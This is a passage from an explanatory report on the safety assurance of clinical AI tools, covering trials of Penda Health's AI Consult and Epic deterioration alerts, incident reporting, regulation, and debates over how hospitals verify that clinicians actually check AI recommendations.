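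One proposed solution was to run the software on the ambulance service's own computers. Rees and colleagues warned that this could shift responsibility for safety assurance from the developer to the service, which had no experience of such work. The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* reports that the team completed the staff interviews and began the safety case. The published accounts do not explain why Danish call-takers did not benefit. A service buying similar software must therefore choose between fewer false alarms, better training and a stricter protocol without knowing which would help.

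### Penda Health's consultation aid

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients. Clinical officers often have no senior colleague to consult. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. The tool uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians had to press a button to use the first version of the system. They also had to choose one of four prompts, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. That works only if clinicians know when they need help and have time to ask for it. Version 2.0 checks the notes automatically as the clinician writes them. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one.

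OpenAI also helped to evaluate the tool. In a study published in 2025, its researchers and Penda compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The researchers said these results had required actively encouraging clinicians to use it.

A separate trial tested whether patients did better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Some of the authors worked for Penda, but none listed OpenAI as an affiliation. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency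 care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. This comparison is misleading because the two groups of patients were spread differently across clinics. At one clinic, for instance, the analysis included 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, and its results make a benefit that large unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one.

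Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in notes written by clinicians who had the tool. However, these clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a better note does not always mean that the clinician reasoned better or treated the patient differently. Clinicians with and without the tool showed no clear difference in whether they prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly.

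The trial also shows what clinicians did with critical alerts. A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 of them:

| Panel's finding | Alerts |
|---|---|
| The AI's advice was definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| The advice was neutral | 40 |
| The advice was somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| The clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| The clinician followed it partly | 573 |
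| The clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| The clinician's response was clinically justified | 284 |
| The clinician's response was not justified | 716 |

Only 82 alerts gave neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to good advice. The panel may have missed reasons that nobody wrote down, such as a patient being unable to afford a test. Still, the pattern is the reverse of automation bias. The invented hazard log for AI Clinician had an entry for a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation. A log for AI Consult would also need one for a clinician who sees a sound warning and doesn't act on it.

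A newer model than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but the panel already approved of 92% of the advice in these alerts, so a better model alone would not remove most of the problem. Agweyu and colleagues offered no incentives to follow the alerts because they wanted to see the tool's effect in ordinary use. That may partly explain why the earlier study looked more favourable, although it also measured errors in care rather than patient outcomes.

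Workload is difficult to assess from the trial. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the alerts took little extra time, perhaps partly because clinicians did not spend long on them. The tool's effect did not clearly differ between day and night or between weekdays and weekends, but with only 196 treatment failures, the researchers could easily have missed such a difference.

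### Alerts that go to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, software in its electronic records that scores each patient's risk of serious decline from 0 to 100. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a committee decided in 2023 to send the most urgent alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's own doctor. This team comes to the ward when a patient deteriorates. The committee wanted to avoid delays and spare ward staff the extra work.

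In *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, Pennic (2026) describes software that recalculates a patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record. If the score passes 60, the software messages the rapid response team's phones, unless the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care or has triggered a similar alert within the past six hours. Ward staff no longer have to notice a score on a screen, decide that it matters and call for help. The hospitals reduced oversensitive alerts and piloted the system with different kinds of teams before introducing it everywhere.

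The study, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that mortality among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the change. The share of hospital stays with a call to the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

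Pennic writes that the study "proved" the alerts drove the fall in deaths, but a before-and-after comparison cannot prove this, because other things change too. The odds of death fell by 24% based on the raw percentages, but by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk. Part of the fall therefore reflected a different mix of patients, and the adjustment may have missed other differences. The group was also still installing its new Epic records system during 2024, when the alerts went live in all its hospitals.

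The size of the effect also suggests that the extra team calls were not the only cause. For every 100 high-risk stays, about 12 more involved a team call and between four and five fewer ended in death. If the extra calls explained the whole difference, one in three would have saved a life. More plausibly, the alerts also brought the team earlier to patients who would have needed it anyway, and staff became more attentive to deterioration. The researchers credit a combination of training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the team.

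This redesign saves some work but shifts other work to the team that answers calls. A hospital that copied it would need a team able to answer about 50% more calls from high-risk patients. If one critical care nurse covers the whole building at night, the delay could move from the bedside to the team.

### How much the change in work explains

Two other studies of early warning tools had stronger designs. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) followed 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where an alert from the same Epic index prompted nurses and doctors to respond together. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be very similar except that they don't trigger the alert. The alert and joint response reduced the combined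 risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

This study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, but in New Jersey the plan included making more of these calls. A manager who sees them rise on a dashboard therefore needs to know how the hospital expects staff to use the tool before judging whether the rise is good.

NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use a warning tool based on nurses' real-time notes. Deaths in hospital were 0.55% with the tool and 0.95% without it, or one fewer for every 250 patients. This is good evidence that such a tool can save lives in routine use. It might work less well on a short-staffed ward, because nurses who fall behind with their notes also give the software less data.

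| Study | What it compared | What it can attribute | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blomberg and colleagues | Calls with the alert shown or hidden at random | The effect of showing the alert | False alarms, training and protocol as reasons for the weak effect |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinicians with or without the tool at random | The effect of having the tool | The quality of the advice and the way the tool displays it |
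| Rutgers Health | Patients before and after the change | An association with the whole programme | The alerts, training, who receives the alerts and other changes over time |
| *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* | Patients just above and below the threshold | The effect of the alert and joint response on patients near the threshold | The alert and the joint response |
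| NEJM Journal Watch | Hospital units with or without the tool at random | The effect of the tool and staff's response to it | The warning and the response |

None of these studies isolates the effect of redesigning the work. A trial could do so by using the same software and threshold on every ward and randomly assigning wards to send alerts either to the bedside nurse or to the rapid response team. Comparing Copenhagen with New Jersey cannot isolate the effect, because the software, the emergency and the staff all differ. Redesign is still a promising explanation, because call-takers had to fit the alert into a conversation they were already having, whereas the rapid response team's job is to answer such alerts.

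### Who notices when use changes

A trial lasts months, but a hospital may use a tool for years. Staff turn over, managers change the rota, and a check that everyone made in the first month may become rare, so someone has to monitor for such changes.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Doctors helped develop and test the tool in nearly all the projects, but no study described a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee it afterwards. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. The review does not establish this, because a paper about building and launching a tool may leave out what the hospital did later. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample and reported everything, the true share of deployments with formal oversight could be as high as 22%.

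According to Rutgers Health, the hospital group RWJBarnabas continuously monitored the index's performance at its main hospital before the wider launch. But the STPA study found that nobody at the Department of Veterans Affairs was responsible for examining the data on how thousands of decision-support rules performed. Both cases concern the software's performance, not how staff use it.

The trials revealed some problems that might have gone unnoticed for longer in a routine service. In Copenhagen, the servers were too small, and the software failed to process a quarter of all emergency calls. At Penda, the team found and corrected a configuration error that had given some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult. The trial's design also assumed one clinician per patient, but more than one clinical officer handled 306 of the visits, partly because of shift changes. In such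 visits, the first clinician could see a warning that the second has to act on.

The Copenhagen team recorded the time of every alert, including those that call-takers ignored. An ambulance service could keep doing this after a trial and compare busy nights with quiet ones. It would still need someone to listen to a sample of the calls, because an ignored false alarm looks the same as an ignored cardiac arrest until the service learns what happened to the patient.

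### What incident reports leave out

Hospitals already learn about problems by asking staff to report incidents. In *More than algorithms* (2023), David Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 reports about machine-learning medical devices that the FDA had received between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with the device accounted for 93% of the reports, most often because of its input data. Only 7% concerned how someone used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm.

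People may misuse such devices more often than the reports suggest. Manufacturers submit most device reports in the United States, and they can more easily spot a faulty image than a hurried reading of it. Staff may also report a problem with use only after it has hurt someone, which would make such problems look rare and dangerous. The reports also predate the spread of language models in clinics.

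Penda's trial shows how much an incident system based on harm can miss. Researchers telephoned patients three and 14 days after their visits and recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths). Independent reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult, so even a perfect incident system would have produced no reports of serious harm from the tool. But the expert panel found 716 unjustified responses in a sample of 1,000 critical alerts, and most of those patients probably recovered anyway.

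Reports are also slow to reveal a change in practice. In the invented intensive care unit, three doctors together let through about 0.6 seriously wrong recommendations a night, and two doctors who choose at random which ones to check let through about two. Suppose that one in 100 of these errors causes harm that someone recognises and reports. If the unit moves permanently from three doctors to two, this happens:

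| | Three doctors | Two doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that doctors check properly | 100% | 40% |
| Serious errors that get through in 30 nights | 18 | 61 |
| Average time between incident reports | 167 nights | 49 nights |

Errors more than triple on the first night, but managers might wait seven weeks for the first report and would need several more to recognise a trend. Someone who observed 50 recommendations in the first week would see doctors properly check only about 20.

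Staff have little reason to report such adaptations. A doctor who skims a recommendation and sees the patient improve has no incident to describe, and may regard the shortcut as a good use of time on a busy night. Staff may also fear the consequences of reporting, as the nurses in the SAM project did when they hid the use of unprescribed drugs from their managers. Safety investigations can uncover these habits because investigators ask how people normally do the job. But an investigation usually begins after a patient has been harmed, long after the habit has formed on that ward, and may never extend to other wards.

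### What the rules require after deployment

In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers of medical devices to follow a written plan for collecting information about their products in use and to report serious incidents to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 also require manufacturers and hospitals to collect and review safety concerns and incidents reported after a system goes live. None of these rules specifically requires anyone to measure how often clinicians check an AI tool's output. A hospital can meet its duty to review reports even if clinicians have stopped checking and nobody has reported it.

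The European Union's medical device law comes closer, because it requires manufacturers to actively gather data on a device throughout its life and use it to improve usability as well as safety and performance. Their plans for clinical follow-up must aim to identify "possible systematic misuse", which a manufacturer could reasonably apply to doctors who routinely accept recommendations without reading them. However, the law defines a reportable incident mainly as a fault in the device or its instructions, including user error caused by the device's ergonomic features. If a doctor misses a wrong recommendation because two colleagues are off sick, it may be unclear whether anyone has to report it.

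The EU's AI Act would go further. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data and evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include effective human oversight. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. Together, they could support a duty to check that oversight works in practice, especially if the instructions told hospitals what to measure. But both articles are subject to the same delay until August 2028 as Article 14, and the proposed revision of device law could prevent them from applying directly to medical devices.

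In the United States, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. User error counts as a possible cause, so these rules cover more of what clinicians do than the European definition of an incident, but again only after harm or a malfunction. The FDA can order further surveillance of particular devices. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how clinicians interact with them, but this request creates no duties.

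Some software falls outside device rules. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was not within its remit. In the United States, device reporting duties do not cover decision-support software that meets the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act. That exemption applies only if professionals can review the basis of each recommendation, but it does not require anyone to check whether they do so once the software is in use.

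## The case for and against building AI assurance on this distinction

British, European and American rules do not yet specifically require hospitals to measure how often clinicians check AI output. Safety researchers disagree about whether the difference between work-as-imagined and work-as-done gives hospitals a reason to do so anyway. Some critics find the idea too vague to test, while others think engineers have used it for decades under other names.

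### The case for the distinction

The best argument for building assurance on the distinction between work-as-imagined and work-as-done is modest. In the invented hazard log for AI Clinician, the sepsis software, the "low" likelihood rating depends on a doctor's review. Neither testing the software nor reading its instructions can establish that doctors on a particular ward do this review well enough. Even a critic who dislikes the vocabulary must either find out what the doctors do or accept the higher rating.

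Studying actual work also reveals controls that are documented but not carried out, such as the second nurse's check in the SAM project's intensive care unit, which conflicted with another policy. Software faults can also go unnoticed. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2016 survey suggesting that faults in decision support are usually found by chance, most often (83%) during a real patient's care.

The distinction also widens the analysis from the tool to the clinical pathway. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) describes how emergency departments cope with crowding, for example by ordering tests early. An AI tool trained on past records might treat an order for a certain blood test as a warning sign because doctors ordered it mainly when they suspected a heart attack. If staff on a crowded day order the test for every patient with chest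 pain, the tool could overestimate the risk for many of these patients. Testing the tool on records from quieter days would not reveal this problem.

Finally, the distinction helps investigators explain failures without blaming staff. *Do healthcare professionals work around safety standards, and should we be worried?* (Clark, Lawton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 papers on workarounds, such as giving a drug without scanning the patient's wristband. Twenty-five reported organisational causes, including workload, poor training and conflicting rules. An investigator who knows this may ask why a doctor had 45 recommendations to review before asking why the doctor missed one. However, the review included only papers with a Safety-II perspective, which were likely to focus on organisational causes, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

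### Is the gap too vague to test?

The distinction became popular as part of Safety-II, Hollnagel's approach to studying what goes right. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, dismisses Safety-II and two related schools of thought as a collection of untested propositions. Cooper found no peer-reviewed evidence that the three schools reduce accidents or injuries. Their central concept, resilience, also has many competing definitions. Cooper disputes that the gap between imagined and actual work was a discovery, because job and task analysts have used techniques that recognise it since the 1960s.

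*A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning*, which supports the theory, says that nobody can completely eliminate the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done in a complex setting. This is another difficulty for the theory, because if every workplace has a gap, a safety officer learns almost nothing from finding one on a particular ward.

Sympathetic researchers concede much of this. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested Safety-II in practice, and that FRAM gives little guidance on what to do once analysts have described how work varies. They recommend combining Safety-II with traditional methods, using strict routines for predictable work and allowing more flexibility where conditions change. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, share Cooper's complaint about a lack of empirical progress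 but propose a different remedy. They want researchers to concentrate more on describing work and less on prescribing changes to it.

Cooper's criticism is serious for Safety-II as a programme for preventing accidents, and AI assurance has the same weakness. The trials in Copenhagen and Nairobi compared care with and without the software, but did not test whether fewer patients come to harm when a hospital compares imagined with actual work.

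A safety case, though, depends on specific claims that a hospital can test, not on the general theory. Suppose it claims that doctors properly check at least 90% of AI Clinician's recommendations on every kind of shift, but an observer on short-staffed nights sees them properly check only 40 out of 50. If the claim were true, a result that low would occur by chance only about once in 40 samples, so the hospital should withdraw the claim for those nights. The calculation treats the 50 cases as independent, so the observer should spread them over several nights and doctors.

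The idea's age is not a reason to ignore it either. Cooper regards exploring the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done as equivalent to an ordinary risk assessment. By that standard, a hazard log that lists a doctor's review without any evidence for it is a poor risk assessment, whatever one thinks of Safety-II. The psychologist Rebecca Lawton similarly argues in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* (2018) that we should not dismiss Safety-I just because organisations often apply it badly.

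### Whether systems engineering already covers it

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is even harsher about Safety-II. In *Safety III* (2020), she calls it "a giant step backward" and Hollnagel's account of Safety-I a strawman. She says that in 40 years she had never met an engineer who believed that designers could foresee and prevent everything. She argues that engineers keep people in systems because people can adapt, but that people can adapt successfully only if the system's design allows it. In her view, Safety-II concentrates on the operator and neglects that design.

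Leveson's alternative, Safety-III, sets three conditions for expecting a person to recover from a hazard. The table applies them to the invented intensive care unit.

| Condition | What the doctor using AI Clinician needs | What could go wrong on a short-staffed night |
|---|---|---|
| The person learns of the hazard in time to prevent harm. | To see the recommendation before the nurse changes the infusion | The doctor is with another patient when it appears. |
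| The person has accurate, timely information. | A warning that the fluid record is incomplete | Staff are hours behind with the record, and the software does not detect this. |
| The person has a way to act. | The ability to reject the dose or stop the infusion | The doctor notices the error but nobody is free to go to the pump. |

An analyst could fill in the last column without using the terms work-as-imagined and work-as-done. But *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* states that STPA does not provide "an effective basis" for analysing the distinction. The paper gives no argument for this claim, and the later study at the US Department of Veterans Affairs counts against it, because analysts there used STPA and found an understaffed IT team and unmonitored rules, which are facts about actual work.

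The analysts learned them from interviews, however. STPA prompts analysts to ask about feedback and working conditions, but STPA, SHARD and bow-tie diagrams do not supply the observations. If everyone taking part wrongly believes that doctors check each recommendation, an STPA could produce a better diagram that still contains this mistake.

Leveson's own work also offers a way to keep such beliefs under review. A Flight Safety Foundation presentation (2018) based on it attributes accidents to assumptions that were wrong from the start or became wrong over time. It recommends identifying vulnerabilities, listing the existing controls and the assumptions behind them, developing indicators, and planning what to do next. Leveson's *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program* includes assumptions about management and organisation as well as engineering.

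For AI Clinician, one assumption might be that no doctor has more than 30 recommendations to check in a night. The hospital could compare the rota with the number of patients every evening and act before the shift begins if any doctor would exceed that limit. It would still need to observe whether doctors check the recommendations when they have time. Leveson would call the limit of 30 an assumption and Hollnagel would call it part of work-as-imagined, but the hospital would need to make the same checks in either case.

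Leveson is right that good systems engineering can include the distinction between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. But she also acknowledges that many designers and engineering standards assume operators will detect and correct errors, and she counts healthcare among the fields least successful at reducing accidents. The two terms are therefore most useful to hospitals whose safety analysis does not yet meet her standard.

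### Normalisation of deviance

Analysts who treat departures from procedure as normal may end up excusing dangerous ones. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this can happen, using the case of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. After earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas had damaged some of the rubber rings sealing the booster rockets' joints, which the design was not supposed to allow. The shuttles had returned safely, so engineers and managers came to accept the damage as a tolerable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and it happened even though people largely followed NASA's procedures for accepting risks.

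A hospital could repeat this mistake while trying to learn from actual work. A safety officer might observe that doctors skip half the checks, find no recorded harm, and change the hazard log to say that doctors check "when appropriate". If the officer leaves the likelihood at "low", the log describes the work more accurately without improving the estimate of risk.

Some workarounds are clearly hazardous even when staff have a good reason for them. Concentrated potassium can stop the heart if it enters the blood too fast, so hospitals restrict its use. In one study in the review by Clark and colleagues, 73% of physicians had transferred the drug from prefilled syringes into empty ones when they thought a patient needed it. Across the review, six papers suggested that workarounds benefited patients more often than they harmed them, and four described negative effects, but these findings reflected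 people's perceptions rather than measured outcomes.

Hollnagel would reply that the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done is a source of information, and that managers should keep the variation in people's work "within acceptable limits". Leveson objects that this is harder than it sounds. An operator can repeat an unsafe action for years without an accident because the other conditions needed to cause one have not yet occurred, so a good outcome does not prove that the action was safe.

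Cooper cites deep-sea fishing as evidence that people need firmer limits. Skippers who decide alone when to stop keep fishing in increasingly dangerous conditions, while formal safety structures have halved the rate of fatal incidents. The example supports having limits, but it is an unfair test of Hollnagel's view because he does not propose letting people set their own.

Hollnagel's reply works only if someone sets the limits in advance, based on the possible harm rather than on which shortcuts have been harmless so far. For AI Clinician, the hospital might decide that no doctor may approve an increase in fluid without examining the patient, however busy the shift. It might let doctors skim recommendations that match the current dose, provided that someone has first measured how often those are wrong. If doctors could not keep to the first limit on a night with two doctors on duty, the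 hospital would have to change the staffing or how it used the software, rather than relax the limit.

### When observation becomes surveillance

Hospitals can use the same data to learn about work and to control the people who do it. Verhagen and colleagues argue that studying everyday work is less threatening than investigating harm to a patient, where questions of blame can get mixed up with the wish to learn. This is probably true when a researcher spends a week on a ward, but it is less true of audit logs, which cover every shift and record who did what. If a patient dies in March, a manager or lawyer may be able to use the logs to check how many charts the doctor opened before acting on AI advice in January.

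If a hospital disciplines a doctor who admits to skipping checks, other staff will probably disclose less. The SAM nurses were already reluctant to tell their managers about unprescribed drugs, and Clark and colleagues found papers acknowledging that staff who work outside a standard to provide care may be professionally vulnerable.

One precaution is to report figures by type of shift instead of by person. This is difficult on a small unit, because if only two doctors were on duty one night, anyone with the rota can work out whom the figure describes. Combining all the two-doctor nights over three months would make individuals harder to identify and still show whether checking declines when staff are short. The hospital also has to decide in advance when an observer must intervene, because nobody can promise to stay silent while a doctor gives a dangerous dose.

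The risk of surveillance is a good reason to limit who sees the data, but it does not justify collecting none. Without observation, the hospital would depend entirely on what staff report about their own checking, and fear of punishment can distort those reports too.

### Responsibility without control

Describing a short-staffed ward more accurately does not add a doctor to it, and may leave the existing doctors to take the blame. Lawton and colleagues argue that a clinician who has the final say over AI advice can become a "liability sink", drawing liability away from others whose earlier decisions contributed to the harm, much as a heat sink draws heat away from an electronic component. They warn that AI companies risk creating this role when they simply add a clinician as the final checkpoint.

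In the hypothetical intensive care unit, the developer built software that has no access to a patient's complete fluid balance, the hospital bought it, and a manager staffed the night shift with two doctors. The doctor who approves a harmful dose made none of those decisions but is the easiest person to link to the harm.

Praising staff for adapting can make this worse. Clark and colleagues report a concern that when staff quietly adjust to problems, managers can avoid inconvenient truths and shift accountability for failures to frontline staff. For example, a manager who admires how well two doctors coped may feel less need to find a third doctor.

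Evidence about actual work can also help the doctor. Once the hospital has recorded that doctors on two-doctor nights properly check only 40% of recommendations, its managers cannot credibly claim to have relied on the check. The record also makes skipped checks a predictable part of how the software is used, which a manufacturer following ISO 14971 has to consider. But a lawyer could use the same record against the doctor, so recording how the work is done does not by itself settle who is liable.

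The objection is therefore correct unless someone who controls the working conditions has to act on the findings. The safety case could limit the software to the number of recommendations that staff have time to check. Two doctors with 90 minutes each can properly check 36 recommendations a night, enough for 12 of the 30 patients. The hospital could switch the software off for the other 18, and the rota manager would have to approve this. Those 18 patients would lose any benefit of the advice, so the effect of being a doctor short would appear in the manager's records as well as in the doctors' workload.

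### What continuous study would cost

Cooper warns that monitoring everyday variation could become a costly, bureaucratic exercise with no proven benefit. Cooper's example is a Dutch registry of Parkinson's disease care, which its organisers abandoned because the administrative burden was too high and poor reporting made the results useless for improving care. Verhagen and colleagues accept that hospitals already struggle to investigate all their adverse events.

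In the invented unit, an observer who follows one doctor through a 12-hour shift sees between 30 and 45 recommendations. Observing one fully staffed and one short-staffed shift every three months would take roughly 96 hours a year for each AI tool. For 20 tools, that is 1,920 hours, or about one full-time job, not counting the time needed to analyse the notes. A large hospital could probably manage this. A small one might not, partly because the nurse best qualified to observe may be needed to fill a staffing gap on the ward.

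Thomas and colleagues argue that hazard analysis can save money because faults cost more to fix once a system is in use. That is a better argument for analysis before deployment than for years of observation afterwards.

Hospitals can keep the cost of observation down by observing most closely where the safety case relies on a human check and a missed error could cause serious harm. A tool that sorts routine letters may need no observation at all. Verhagen and colleagues also suggest building on existing work, for instance by studying everyday practice in areas where incident investigations have already found problems. Doctors could also use the meetings where they review deaths and complications to discuss cases that went as expected.

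Manufacturers could share the cost of observation, since they benefit when a clinician's check lowers the risk rating. A hospital might require a contribution as a condition of purchase, but it should choose the observers itself because the manufacturer has an interest in the result. Cost is a strong objection to watching everything continuously, but a weak one to occasionally sampling the checks on which a safety case depends.

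### When AI acts without case-by-case review

All these arguments assume that a clinician looks at each case. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for software that may do more than advise. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from that proposal.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Provides information | Lists the risks of a caesarean section |
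| A1: advisory decision support | Gives advice | Recommends a dose of fluid |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action, which a person must authorise in each case | Drafts an insulin order for the doctor to sign |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within limits without a person authorising each case at the time | Changes an insulin pump's rate within a set range |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts as it goes | Adjusts a patient's diabetes treatment over several months |

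Each level applies to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so one product could be at A1 for one job and A3 for another. Authorisation at A2 must be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so the level depends partly on what clinicians do. Suppose AI Clinician prepared orders and a doctor on the two-doctor night approved all 45 but had time to check only 18. The hospital would have classified the software as A2, but for the other 27 orders the software would in effect be working at A3, without the limits and safeguards that A3 requires.

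A service could also move away from individual review in planned stages. Suppose an AI prescribes for acne, using only a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. In Liu and Liu's terms, this service would start at A2 and move to A3 after 100 patients.

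These numbers give only limited reassurance about rare errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance of no such mistake among the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of none among the first 500. This assumes the physician would recognise every mistake. If the service later issued 200 prescriptions a week and a physician sampled 20 of them, the physician would see about one such mistake every ten weeks. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, which a patient can usually stop using, but not for a vasopressor, which can harm a patient within minutes.

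One advantage of ending case-by-case review is that nobody can lower the risk rating in the safety case by assuming that a clinician checks each decision, so the software and its limits have to be safe enough without that check. But the hospital or company loses whatever clinicians used to do unasked, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood a question.

The distinction still applies, but to different people's work. A safety case for AI prescribing may assume that patients report pregnancies and allergies accurately, that the physician reads the weekly sample carefully, and that someone suspends the service if the sample reveals a problem. Any of these could be wrong in practice. The physician could also become a liability sink for prescriptions that nobody asked them to see.

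Liu and Liu recommend an "autonomy safety case" that ties the software's authority to evidence from the particular deployment, with controls to downgrade or suspend its actions when the supporting conditions fail. Their article is a viewpoint, and they say independent researchers still need to test whether people classify systems consistently and what the controls would cost. Staffing could be one of the supporting conditions. An intensive care unit could let the software prepare orders when three doctors are on duty but only provide information when there are two, as long as the software has an accurate record of who has turned up for the shift.
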